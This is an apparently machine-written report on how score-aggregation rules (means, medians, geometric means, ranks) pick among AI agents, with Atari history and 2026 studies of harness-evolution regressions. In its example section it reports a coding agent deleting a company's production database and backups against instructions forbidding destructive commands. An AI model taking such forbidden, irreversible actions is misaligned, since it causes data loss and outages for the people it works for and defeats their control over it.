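# Combining Scores Across Tasks When Selecting AI Agents: Averages, Worst Cases and Ranks

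## The score table and the decisions made from it

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions such as opening files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. People who build or buy agents test them on several kinds of work, and to choose one they must turn many scores into a single ranking or winner. An aggregation rule is any fixed way of doing that. The most familiar rule is the average. Worst-case rules use only an agent's lowest score or its few lowest scores. Rank-based rules use only which agent beat which on each kind of work, ignoring by how much. These rules can produce different winners from the same scores, and the choice of rule matters most when an agent has improved on nearly every kind of work but failed badly on at least one.

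### What a score belongs to

A model's harness is the software around it, made up of prompts, tools and control code that a developer can change without retraining the model. *MESH-Harness* (Shang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the code that organises what the model sees, keeps track of state and coordinates calls to tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reminds developers that testing an agent tests the model and harness together. A harness tuned for one model can lower another model's score. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tuned a harness around Claude Opus 5.5 and then ran it with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a set of office tasks, Gemini scored 68.41 out of 100 with the tuned harness and 73.89 with the plain starting harness. The same model with two versions of a harness therefore counts as two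 agents, each with its own scores.

In this report, a task is a kind of work with its own score, such as code repair. The individual tests within a task are test cases, and a benchmark suite is a set of tasks. Anthropic uses "task" differently, to mean a single test with defined inputs and success criteria.

Even the score for a single task often combines grades from several attempts at each test case, because a model's output varies from run to run. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their agents eight times on each of the 97 test cases in τ³-Banking, a benchmark of banking work. One of their starting agents succeeded in 27.4% of all attempts, yet it solved 54.6% of the cases at least once. Anthropic describes a stricter measure, the chance that every attempt succeeds. An agent that gets a case right 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of getting it right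 three times in a row. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may care most about whether the agent solves a case at least once, but a bank's customers would want it to succeed every time. The other figures can't be recovered later from the one the tester puts in the table.

### The table

A score table has one row for each agent and one column for each task, with *s*(*i*, *j*) denoting the score of agent *i* on task *j*. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) sets out evaluation data in this form. It illustrates the problem of choosing an overall winner with an unusual pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. The results are hard to combine because cycling yields a time, basketball a count of baskets and synchronised swimming a judges' mark.

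Agent benchmarks have the same trouble with units. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and publishes rankings, includes in its index one evaluation scored as an Elo rating, the kind of number that chess players get from wins and losses against each other. To average this rating with percentages, the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and caps the result at both ends. Twenty rating points therefore count as much as one percentage point on another test with the same weight. The firm had to choose this conversion rate because the ratings don't determine one.

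An aggregation rule takes the whole score table as input and returns one ranking or one chosen agent. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) defines such a rule as a function from a matrix of scores to an ordering of the models. People use these rules because a table can have too many scores to compare one at a time. The paper's smaller table has 22 models and 57 school and professional subjects, and its larger table has 4,507 models and 24 tasks, which makes more than 108,000 scores.

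### What people decide from it

People who run public leaderboards have to rank every agent without knowing what each reader wants one for. The Artificial Analysis index covers nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general) and gives each category 25% of the total. In one snapshot that Raschka, a machine-learning writer, reproduces, the model Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, which gives it a total of 26.0. A reader who sorts by the total can miss that the model's score for knowledge work is about three times its score for science.

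The weights also determine how much a serious fault can lower an agent's overall score. One evaluation in the index, AutomationBench-AA, tests agents on office workflows across several simulated business applications. An agent scores zero on any test case in which it breaks a guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and that the agent had to keep true. But the evaluation makes up 5% of the index, so an agent that broke a guardrail in every case would lose at most five points out of 100 overall.

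A company choosing which version of a model to release has fewer candidates than a leaderboard, so it can examine each more closely. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how a Microsoft team chose among versions of a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. The team samples one saved version every 100 training steps and runs it on 19 examples built from failures it had already seen. It then tests the promising versions on four larger benchmarks, using composite scores only to shorten the list further. Staff try the remaining versions inside the editor, and the best go to controlled experiments with real users. The team accepts a version only if it achieves the intended improvement without a statistically significant decline on any of several guardrail metrics, such as how many suggestions users dismiss. The team requires this because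 a gain on one metric can mask a regression on another.

Harness changes also go through release decisions, and even a small edit can do harm. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic shipped a new line in the prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions in the evaluations it ran. After users complained about quality, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The original score table did not include that evaluation, so better aggregation would not have helped. Every rule discussed below has the same limit, because it can only weigh the tasks in the table.

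The newest use of score tables is automated search, in which a language model rewrites an agent's harness, a program tests the result, and the cycle repeats with little human involvement. Wang and colleagues separate three decisions within such a search:

- **Choosing a parent.** The parent is the existing agent that the search will modify next. The system in *Hyperagents* (2026) picks parents at random, with higher-scoring agents more likely to come up and agents that already have many offspring less likely.
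- **Admitting a new version.** Some searches accept every revision. *Scale and Selection* (2026) compares that policy with a rule called Champion-Challenger, under which a new harness replaces the current one only if it scores strictly higher on the same test cases.
- **Picking the final agent.** Shang and colleagues keep an archive of every harness they have evaluated, choose one by its score on validation cases, and only then test it on cases that the search never used.

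The admission rule made a visible difference in the robot-control experiments of *Scale and Selection*. The agent got worse within ten rounds when the search accepted everything, but it kept improving over thirty rounds with Champion-Challenger. A strict comparison can still mislead when the table is tiny. In one run with five training cases, the search promoted a single challenger, which raised success from 20% to 40% by solving one more case. On held-out cases, the promoted harness succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 51% for the original.

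An automated search also applies its rule far more often than a release team does. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, each run has ten rounds, and in each round language models propose five harnesses and choose among them. Any loss the rule allows in an early round becomes part of the agent that later rounds build on.

### The equal-weight mean in 2026

For all these decisions the usual starting point is still the mean. Gordienko and colleagues call it the default in many benchmark suites, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise describes ranking by mean accuracy as what standard leaderboards do. The "workspace" score in the November 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues, which is also the source of the 68.41 and 73.89 above, shows the practice in detail. It combines three benchmarks of office and professional work:

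| Benchmark | Test cases | What its score measures | Weight |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| JobBench | 65 | Weighted share of a grading rubric satisfied | 1/3 |
| GDPval | 220 | How often the agent's work beats an expert's | 1/3 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | Share of single attempts that satisfy the rubric | 1/3 |

With each benchmark's score on a scale from 0 to 100, the formula for a harness *H* is

workspace(*H*) = (JobBench(*H*) + GDPval(*H*) + APEX-Agents(*H*)) / 3.

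Giving the three workspace benchmarks equal weight is a choice that affects the score. Each benchmark counts for a third, so one JobBench case moves the workspace score roughly seven times as far as one APEX-Agents case. If every test case counted the same, APEX-Agents would make up 63% of the total and JobBench under 9%. For text classification, Yu and colleagues pool eight datasets and give every example the same weight, so larger datasets count for more. A paper could reasonably defend either convention in either domain.

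The workspace mean also has two uses. The search uses it as the performance measure for selecting harnesses, and the paper reports it as the final result, computed on separate test cases. The language model that makes the selection is also instructed to consider complexity and the risk of regressions. Shang and colleagues use an unweighted mean more cautiously. They optimise a harness separately for each of four task domains and average the four results only to compare methods in a chart. An average used this way can mislead a reader, but it does not affect which agent gets built.

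### Three agents and five tasks

The rules can give different results even in a small, invented example. A company uses agent A and is considering two replacements, B and C. It has scored all three from 0 to 100 on five tasks, where higher is better.

| | Code repair | Test writing | Web research | Data entry | Keeping to a user's permissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent A** (in service) | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
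| **Candidate B** | 98 | 98 | 64 | 64 | 26 |
| **Candidate C** | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 10 |

B is outstanding at programming and slightly worse than A at research and data entry. C is slightly better than A at four of the five tasks. Both candidates collapse on the fifth, meaning that they score far lower on that task than the agent the company would replace. B scores 40 points lower and C scores 56 points lower.

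Three rules, applied correctly to the same table, select three different agents. B has the highest equal-weight mean, and A has the highest minimum score. C wins under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an agent one point per task for each rival it beats on that task.

Such disagreements also occur in real tables. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) reports that on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with 54 models and ten tests, none of the five best models by mean score is among the five best by weakest score.

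The fifth column measures whether an agent stays within what its user has allowed. In April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes rental-management software. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

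A company that followed the mean or the Borda count would replace agent A with one that oversteps its permissions far more often. In return, it would get better programming from B, or two extra points on each of four tasks from C. Better code repair does not restore a deleted database, so the company has to decide whether any gain elsewhere should offset such a loss. If it doesn't, its choice of aggregation rule will settle the question by default.

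## How averages let gains pay for losses

The equal-weight mean ranks B above A, the agent in service, because it adds B's gains and losses together. B scores 32 points higher than A on each of the two programming tasks, a total gain of 64. It scores two points lower on web research, two lower on data entry and 40 lower on keeping to permissions, a total loss of 44. The net gain of 20 points, divided by five tasks, raises the mean from A's 66 to B's 70. Compared with A, C gains eight points in total and loses 56, so its mean is only 56.4.

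A weighted mean does the same sum after giving each task a share of the total. If *w*(*j*) is the weight of task *j*, and the weights add up to 1, then the mean of agent *i* is

*M*(*i*) = *w*(1)·*s*(*i*, 1) + *w*(2)·*s*(*i*, 2) + … + *w*(*n*)·*s*(*i*, *n*).

A weighted average lets an agent offset a one-point loss on task *j* by gaining *w*(*j*)/*w*(*k*) points on task *k*, however low its score on *j* already is. With equal weights, failure on one task lowers the mean less as the number of tasks grows. If scores run from 0 to 100, complete failure on one task lowers the mean by at most 20 points in a suite of five tasks and at most two points in a suite of fifty.

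The company can work out how much weight the permissions task needs before the choice changes. Let that task have weight *w*, with the other four sharing the rest equally. B averages 81 on those four and scores 26 on the permissions task, so its mean is 81(1 − *w*) + 26*w*, or 81 − 55*w*. A scores 66 under any weights. The two are equal when *w* is 15/55, so B beats A unless the permissions task has more than about 27% of the weight. By the same method, C beats A only if the task has less than about 3.4%.

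This break-even weight is easier to debate than the means because it combines how often a kind of work comes up with how much harm a failure does. Suppose only 2% of the agent's jobs test whether it keeps to its permissions. For A to win, a point lost on those jobs would have to do the company more than 18 times as much harm as a point lost on the others. A company may consider that ratio modest if an agent that exceeds its permissions could delete a database.

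### When the mean is the right rule

The mean can be a good choice. Suppose a company gives its agent many jobs each month, knows what share belongs to each task, and has scores that measure the average value of a finished job. The total value of the month's work is then the number of jobs times the weighted mean. An agent with a higher weighted mean delivers more value overall because its gains on some tasks outweigh its losses on others.

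Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, gives a parallel from computer engineering. When a program runs several sections one after another, a second saved in any section shortens the whole run by a second, so the configuration with the lowest arithmetic mean section time finishes first. Nematallah distinguishes this use of a mean from the more familiar one, which is to estimate a typical value from repeated measurements. A mean used for estimation should suit the distribution of the data, whereas one used to rank machines should track the quantity we want more or less of.

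The argument depends on knowing the mix of work. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), a paper on comparing optimisation software, calls the arithmetic mean a natural measure of expected performance. The paper weights each family and size of test problem equally, but warns that a different population of problems could need different weights, and that evaluators must state the weights before interpreting a ranking.

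Averaging also assumes that a point is worth the same on every task. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Arrow* that averaging requires the size of a difference between scores to be meaningful, which it is not for criteria such as interpretability. Converting scores to percentages does not solve this problem, because a company could value an extra 5% of spreadsheets filled in correctly very differently from an extra 5% of permissions respected.

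The losses must also be reversible, because a good long-run average is of little use if one bad job ends the run. A programmer can reject a faulty code repair and ask for another, but lost customer records may be impossible to recover. Finally, the gains and losses must fall on the same party. If B saves the company's programmers time by overstepping limits that its customers set, total value may rise while the customers get nothing for their loss. In the example, the first four tasks could plausibly meet all these conditions, but the permissions task fails the last two.

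### How the scale of the scores decides the winner

Evaluators often rescale scores before averaging so that no task dominates merely because of its units. One common method gives the worst agent on each task 0 and the best agent 1, with the others placed in proportion between them. Applied to the company's table, it gives:

| | Code repair | Test writing | Web research | Data entry | Permissions | Mean |
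|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agent A** | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 |
| **Candidate B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| **Candidate C** | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 |

Rescaling moves A from second place to last, although the agents' original scores have not changed. It divides each task's scores by the gap between the best and worst agents on that task, which is 4 points for web research and 56 for permissions. C's two-point lead over A in web research therefore counts for 0.5, as much as a 28-point lead on permissions.

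These weights also depend on which agents are in the table. If the company drops C and rescales again, the better of the two remaining agents on each task scores 1 and the other scores 0. A then beats B by 0.6 to 0.4. With C included, B ranks above A, even though C does not win.

Using unscaled scores doesn't make the weights neutral either. The three agents differ by at most four points in web research, so under equal weights that task can separate their raw means by no more than 0.8 points, while the permissions task can separate them by up to 11.2. Tasks with widely spread scores therefore largely determine the ranking, whatever their nominal weights.

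Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that a mean also favors progress on easily improved tasks over progress on harder ones, even when the scores have similar scales. If a week's work on a harness can add 20 points to one task or two points to another, spending it on the first raises an equal-weight mean ten times as much. However, a task that every agent has nearly mastered barely affects the ranking, because it offers little room for gains.

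Zhang and Hardt also tested how much scale matters on real leaderboards. They replaced some of a task's correct answers with random labels. This should not change the order of the models on that task, but it pulls their scores closer together, which reduces the task's influence on the mean. They substantially reordered the top of the OpenLLM leaderboard by doing this to different tasks.

Some evaluators instead divide every score by that of a baseline agent. With A as the baseline, B has the highest mean ratio, 1.06 against A's 1.00. With C as the baseline, A leads B, 2.10 to 1.47, because C's score of 10 on permissions turns A's 66 there into a ratio of 6.6. Nematallah warns against taking the arithmetic mean of ratios for this reason.

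### Medians and trimmed means

Several other averages are in common use. On the company's original scores they give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Chosen agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 66 | 70 | 56.4 | B |
| Median | 66 | 64 | 68 | C |
| Interquartile mean | 66 | 74.2 | 68 | B |
| Geometric mean | 66 | 63.4 | 46.3 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 66 | 55.5 | 31.5 | A |

The median is the middle score once an agent's scores are in order. Analysts use it to keep a single outlier from swaying a comparison, but it also hides a real collapse on one task. C has the highest median, 68, despite scoring 10 on permissions. Its median would still be 68 if it scored zero on both permissions and one other task.

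The interquartile mean (IQM) averages the middle half of the scores. A quarter of five tasks is 1.25 tasks, so the calculation has to trim fractions. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written code for processors, gives a definition that handles this. For five tasks it discards the lowest score and a quarter of the next lowest, then does the same at the top. With *x*(1) to *x*(5) as the scores in ascending order,

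IQM = (0.75·*x*(2) + *x*(3) + 0.75·*x*(4)) / 2.5.

Both candidates beat A under this rule, which leaves out both of their permissions scores. B's lead over A grows from four points to about eight because trimming removes B's 26 but keeps one of its 98s at three quarters of its weight.

*SUN* (2026), a paper on how learning agents explore, compares several versions of its method on 13 environments. In one difficult maze, the main version has a coverage score of 0.323 and a variant has 0.091. An IQM across the 13 scores would discard the 0.091 because it is the variant's lowest score, so raising it to 0.323 would not change the variant's IQM.

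### Geometric and power means

The geometric mean multiplies an agent's *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. It counts equal percentage changes equally, whereas the arithmetic mean counts equal point changes equally. B's score on permissions is only 39% of A's, and its programming scores don't make up for so large a percentage drop, so A wins by 66 to about 63.

*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark of harnesses for making long videos, uses the geometric mean because it penalises imbalance but still counts improvements outside the weakest area. In its example, the scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0.75, 0.05) both have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335.

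The geometric mean still lets gains offset losses, but it compares them as ratios rather than as differences in points. *PRISM* (2025), a paper on financial document retrieval, points out that doubling one score makes up for halving another with the same weight. In the company's table, B would have beaten A under the geometric mean if it had scored 32 on permissions, which is less than half of A's 66. A company that wants to rule out such a large drop needs a stricter rule.

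The geometric mean removes the problem of units. Multiplying every agent's score on a task by the same number multiplies all their geometric means by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, uses it to average each model's errors relative to a baseline model, and the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking as long as the ratios stay between 0.01 and 100. The benchmark clips ratios outside those limits, so a forecast with 1,000 times the baseline's error counts the same as one with 100 times.

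Changing the type of average does not always change the ranking much. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses a geometric mean so that benchmarks requiring more or longer outputs don't dominate the total energy figure. Each of its seven benchmarks then contributes between 9% and 20%. The ranking is nearly the same as with an arithmetic mean, with a correlation of at least 0.985 between the two.

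A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so evaluators replace it with a small positive number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, substitutes 0.000000001 and says this should have little effect on other scores. But the choice of number can greatly change the score of an agent that has a zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averaged GPT-5's scores in ten areas of cognitive ability. The arithmetic mean was 58 and the geometric mean was 16, with 0.000001 replacing a zero for long-term memory storage. With 0.000000001 instead, the geometric mean would have been about 8.

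The company would have this problem if it took geometric means of the rescaled scores above. Each of the three agents has at least one zero, so all three would get a geometric mean of zero. Replacing each zero with 0.000001 would give C the highest mean, because C has only one zero, on permissions, while A and B each have two.

Arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, the power means:

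*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

An exponent *p* of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. Lower exponents give weak scores more weight, so the choice of *p* determines how much high scores can make up for low ones. B beats A when *p* is above about 0.37.

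Fourati's results for GPT-5 fall steeply along this range, from 58 at *p* = 1 to 50 at 0.5, 16 at 0 and almost nothing at −0.5. Fourati proposes averaging the results over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives 24. This avoids picking a single exponent, but the answer still depends on the chosen range and on the number that replaces a zero.

An easier check is to compare the arithmetic and geometric means. *The Token Efficiency Index* treats a large disagreement between them as evidence that a high rank depends on offsetting a weak score. In the company's table, the two means rank different agents first, so the company should re-examine B's individual scores. Nematallah reports a similar case in data on more than 9,000 computers. Arithmetic and harmonic means correlate strongly across the set, yet one machine has a slightly lower arithmetic mean than another and a harmonic mean 19% higher.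 Two means can therefore correlate strongly across a leaderboard and still rank the two candidates a buyer is comparing in opposite orders.

### What happened on Atari

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, faced these problems early because they tested agents on dozens of Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the benchmark, noted that scoring differs from game to game. Dividing by a random player's score didn't help much. A random player scores almost nothing in Freeway, so the division turned scores of 10 to 20 into thousands.

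The paper compared five learning methods. One of them, LSH, had a far higher average score than the rest, entirely because of a single game, Zaxxon. The paper also rescaled each game's scores so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1. This kept any one game from dominating the average, but hid how badly all the methods played. In Venture, the best method got 1.0 although none of the five came close to a human's score.

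The field settled on the human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

If the tester played a game badly, the denominator is small and an agent can score thousands of percent. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) lists Crazy Climber, James Bond and Video Pinball as games where this happens. In a score table in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the human world records have a median of 3,716% and a mean of 123,001% on the same scale, which gives a sense of how weak the baseline can be.

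Many papers reported the median instead. But *The Reactor* (2017) pointed out that an agent's median is the same whether it scores zero or 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard game, because both scores fall in the lower half of its results. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) added that developers can raise the median by tuning their agent for the few games near it.

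In 2020 a DeepMind team built an agent for the games that both averages had let others neglect. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, compared it with MuZero, an earlier agent that plans using a learned model of the game:

| Result on 57 games | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean human-normalised score | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 89.9% | 100% |
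| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 116.7% |
| Games above the human baseline | 51 | 57 |

MuZero has the higher mean and the higher median, yet it plays Venture no better than a random player. Its score of 27,469% in Beam Rider adds 482 percentage points to its mean, while reaching human level in Venture would have added fewer than two. A team trying to raise the mean would therefore have had almost no reason to work on Venture.

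Badia and colleagues concentrated on ten difficult games, some of which require hundreds of actions before the first reward. Their agent, Agent57, learns a range of behaviours, from highly exploratory to purely reward-seeking, and a controller learns which to use in each game. Agent57 passed the human baseline in 51 games within its first five billion frames of play. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames. Agent57's mean score was nevertheless much lower than MuZero's, so the team needed other statistics to show the improvement.

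The capped mean was one of those statistics. Capping prevents a very high score in one game from making up for failure in another, although gains below the cap can still offset losses. If the company capped every task at 66, its current agent's level, then A would still average 66, while B would fall to 57.2 and C to 54.8. No candidate could score higher than A under that cap, so it would help the company look for losses but not choose between improvements.

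Other researchers changed the human baseline. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) measured agents against world records and proposed a histogram showing how many games an agent fails, plays poorly or plays at superhuman level. Hafner and colleagues recommended capping record-normalised scores at the record before averaging them. They compared four ways of combining the scores on 55 games. Rainbow beat IQN by 9.12 to 8.85 on the mean score relative to the games tester, but lost by 0.17 to 0.21 on the mean score relative to the records.

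One of their experiments shows that a large change in the mean may not reflect performance on the rest of the games. Removing a single component from their agent, DreamerV2, cut its mean relative to the tester from 11.33 to 5.95, but its median rose slightly, from 1.64 to 1.66, and its capped record mean stayed at 0.25. The mean relative to the tester, taken alone, would suggest that the component had nearly doubled the agent's ability.

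### How researchers report averages now

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) largely set the present convention in reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Their main concern was random variation between training runs. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that comparing medians reliably took roughly 50 to 100 runs, while most papers used three to ten. They recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) of all runs pooled across games, because it gives narrower confidence intervals than the median and is less affected by outliers than the mean.

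Agarwal and colleagues proposed a second measure to accompany the IQM, the optimality gap, which measures how far an agent falls short of a target such as human-level play and gives no credit for exceeding it. Published Atari agents ranked differently on the two measures. Newer algorithms had improved on average but seemed to do worse in the games where they were still below human level. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended performance profiles, which show the failures by plotting the share of runs above every possible score.

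Recent papers follow much of this advice. *CIG* (2026) reports the IQM with confidence intervals alongside the mean and median, and describes this as the accepted practice in the field. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) makes the IQM its primary measure. It first averages the scores across each game's modified versions, so a game with many versions doesn't count more than the others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single training run an anecdote.

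Language-model benchmarks, including the GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU suites that Gordienko and colleagues name, have mostly kept the arithmetic mean, though some newer ones rank by win rate. Using the interquartile mean (IQM), as is conventional in reinforcement learning, would make these rankings less sensitive to a few extreme scores, but it can hide complete failures. An agent that fails completely in a quarter of its runs can have the same IQM as one that does moderately well in them, so anyone choosing between agents by IQM also needs to see the lowest scores.

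## Measured losses behind rising averages

Several studies from 2026 looked for hidden losses in agents whose harnesses a program had rewritten. The researchers kept the model fixed, tested the agent before and after the rewrite, and compared results case by case. Average scores often rose, but the agents also lost some of what they could do before.

### Sixteen evolved agents

Wang and colleagues, whose banking figures appeared earlier, made the most detailed comparison, running four search methods with GPT-5.4. AHE writes debugging reports and makes one testable change at a time. HyperAgents can also rewrite its own search procedure. A-Evolve turns observed behaviour into reusable guidance, and GEPA revises the harness after reviewing a batch of attempts.

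Each method started from two harnesses. In MiniSWE the search could edit the source code, while in Codex it could change only outer parts such as prompts, skills and configuration. The researchers ran every combination on banking work (the 97 cases of τ³-Banking) and on coding work (the 89 cases of Terminal-Bench 2), which gave sixteen final agents. Each search lasted 20 rounds and could learn from only some of the cases. Afterwards they ran the starting and final agents eight times on every case and computed two scores. With *N* cases,

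Avg@8 = successful attempts / (8 × *N*)

Pass@8 = cases solved at least once / *N*.

Avg@8 and Pass@8 can move in opposite directions because additional successes on the same case raise Avg@8 but not Pass@8. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of eight attempts at one case and one of eight at another. Its Avg@8 is 5/16, or 31%, and its Pass@8 is 100%. A new version that always solves the first case and never solves the second scores 50% on both measures, which is a higher Avg@8 but half the Pass@8.

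Eight of the sixteen final agents improved on both Avg@8 and Pass@8, three got worse on both, and four improved on one but got worse on the other. The remaining agent raised its Avg@8 while its Pass@8 stayed the same. In the table below, a gained case is one that the final agent solved at least once and the starting agent never did. A lost case is the reverse.

| Method and harness | Banking: change in Avg@8 | Gained | Lost | Coding: change in Avg@8 | Gained | Lost |
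|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AHE, MiniSWE | +5.4 | 15 | 4 | +4.4 | 4 | 3 |
| HyperAgents, MiniSWE | +5.2 | 13 | 10 | +1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| A-Evolve, MiniSWE | −1.2 | 7 | 6 | +2.1 | 2 | 2 |
| GEPA, MiniSWE | +0.8 | 10 | 6 | +2.7 | 4 | 2 |
| AHE, Codex | +5.9 | 12 | 6 | +2.1 | 5 | 4 |
| HyperAgents, Codex | +6.6 | 11 | 2 | +2.7 | 2 | 5 |
| A-Evolve, Codex | −2.2 | 9 | 8 | −2.0 | 1 | 3 |
| GEPA, Codex | −0.8 | 6 | 9 | −1.8 | 2 | 5 |

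All sixteen agents gained some cases and lost others. The clearest example is HyperAgents with MiniSWE on banking, where Avg@8 rose from 27.4% to 32.6%. The starting agent had solved 53 of the 97 cases at least once, and the final agent failed all eight attempts at ten of those 53. The loss doesn't show in Pass@8 either, which rose by 3.1 points because the final agent solved 13 cases that the starting agent never had.

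Some of these losses must be due to chance. An agent that solves a case one time in eight on average has a 34% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, so even an unchanged agent would seem to gain and lose cases if someone ran it again. When Wang and colleagues compared the first four passes with the last four, some changes in the overall banking scores went in opposite directions.

The largest falls on single cases are less likely to be due to chance, and records of individual attempts suggest what went wrong. One banking agent dropped from five successes in eight to none. In the attempt the researchers examined, it stopped after opening a checking account, although the customer had also asked for a savings account and a transfer of funds. Two other agents filed a customer's dispute with the wrong date. One fell from seven successes to three, and the other from seven to one. A coding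 agent fell from six successes to one after it replaced a working image renderer with another that depended on a file missing from the grading environment.

Wang and colleagues examined 22 large changes of this kind, of which 13 were improvements and nine were declines. Seven of the improvements came from better handling of files and the order of steps. Four of the declines came from wrong details, such as a date or a single character.

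The final agents' scores also changed unevenly on benchmarks that the searches had never used. On customer-service cases from retail, airlines and telecoms, Pass@8 fell for seven of the eight banking agents, but Avg@8 rose for all four that used MiniSWE. On a harder coding benchmark, Pass@8 rose for seven of the eight coding agents, but Avg@8 fell for all four that used MiniSWE. Eight of the eleven agents whose Avg@8 had risen on their own benchmark also cost more per attempt than the agent they started from.

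### Decisions inside the search

Wang and colleagues also tested how well scores guide the choice of which version to modify next (the parent) and which new versions to keep during a search. To study parent choice, they formed four pools, one for each pairing of harness and benchmark. Each pool held the final agents from the four methods, and the same program produced three new versions of each agent. The highest-scoring parent did not have the largest mean improvement in any of the pools.

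In the banking pool with Codex, new versions of the most improvable parent averaged 19.6 points higher than the parent. In the banking pool with MiniSWE, even the most improvable parent's new versions averaged 2.0 points lower than the parent. Three of the methods' own selection rules would have picked the most improvable parent less often than a random choice on banking, but more than twice as often on coding.

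Part of the finding about high-scoring parents may come from how the study measured improvement. It subtracted the parent's own score on 20 or 27 test cases from the mean score of its new versions, so a parent that had scored high by luck would appear to improve less. A strong parent can also produce the best agents without producing the largest gains. For example, new versions that average 42 from a parent that scored 40 have gained only 2 points, but they are better than versions that average 30 from a parent that scored 20, which have gained 10. The experiment gives a reason not to use a parent's score to predict further gains, but it does not show that weaker parents lead to better agents.

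Wang and colleagues took four saved versions from each of the sixteen runs, including the starting agent, and replayed the decision about which to keep. The methods' own rules kept the best version in 15 of the 16 sets. A stricter rule, which required a higher mean than the current version and an average regression of at most 0.05, kept it in only six. Regression here means the fall in the success rate on a case, and gains on other cases do not reduce it.

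The original rules could easily keep the best version, because three of the four methods accept every valid version. The stricter rule's six successes make it look better than it is, because in three of them the best version was the starting agent, which the replay kept automatically. When the search produced the best version, the stricter rule kept it in only three of 13 sets.

The strict rule probably rejected some versions because of noise, since it judged each of 19 or 20 cases on two attempts. If six of 20 cases were coin flips for an agent, an exact copy of that agent would exceed the 0.05 limit about 40% of the time. The rule also required a higher mean, and the replay doesn't show which requirement rejected more good versions. A limit on regressions needs enough attempts per case to distinguish a real loss from bad luck.

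Looser checks can miss small regressions that add up. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a search that checked each edit separately. Regressions too small to fail any one check built up over successive edits until performance visibly dropped.

### When a task drops out of the score

Scores fell much further when a search moved from one kind of work to another. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) used AHE and another method, Meta-Harness, to improve a simple coding harness on one task. They then took the best harness, continued the search on a different task, and retested the result on the first. The tasks were code repair (SWE-Bench), test writing (SWT-Bench) and adding features to existing software (FeatureBench).

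Meta-Harness raised the SWE-Bench score from 82% to 94%, but after five more rounds of evolution on FeatureBench, that score fell to 32%. AHE's harness, which had reached 96% on SWE-Bench, lost 29% of its score in the same experiment. Five rounds on SWT-Bench, a test-writing benchmark, led to larger losses. Meta-Harness lost 98% of its SWE-Bench score, and AHE lost all of it.

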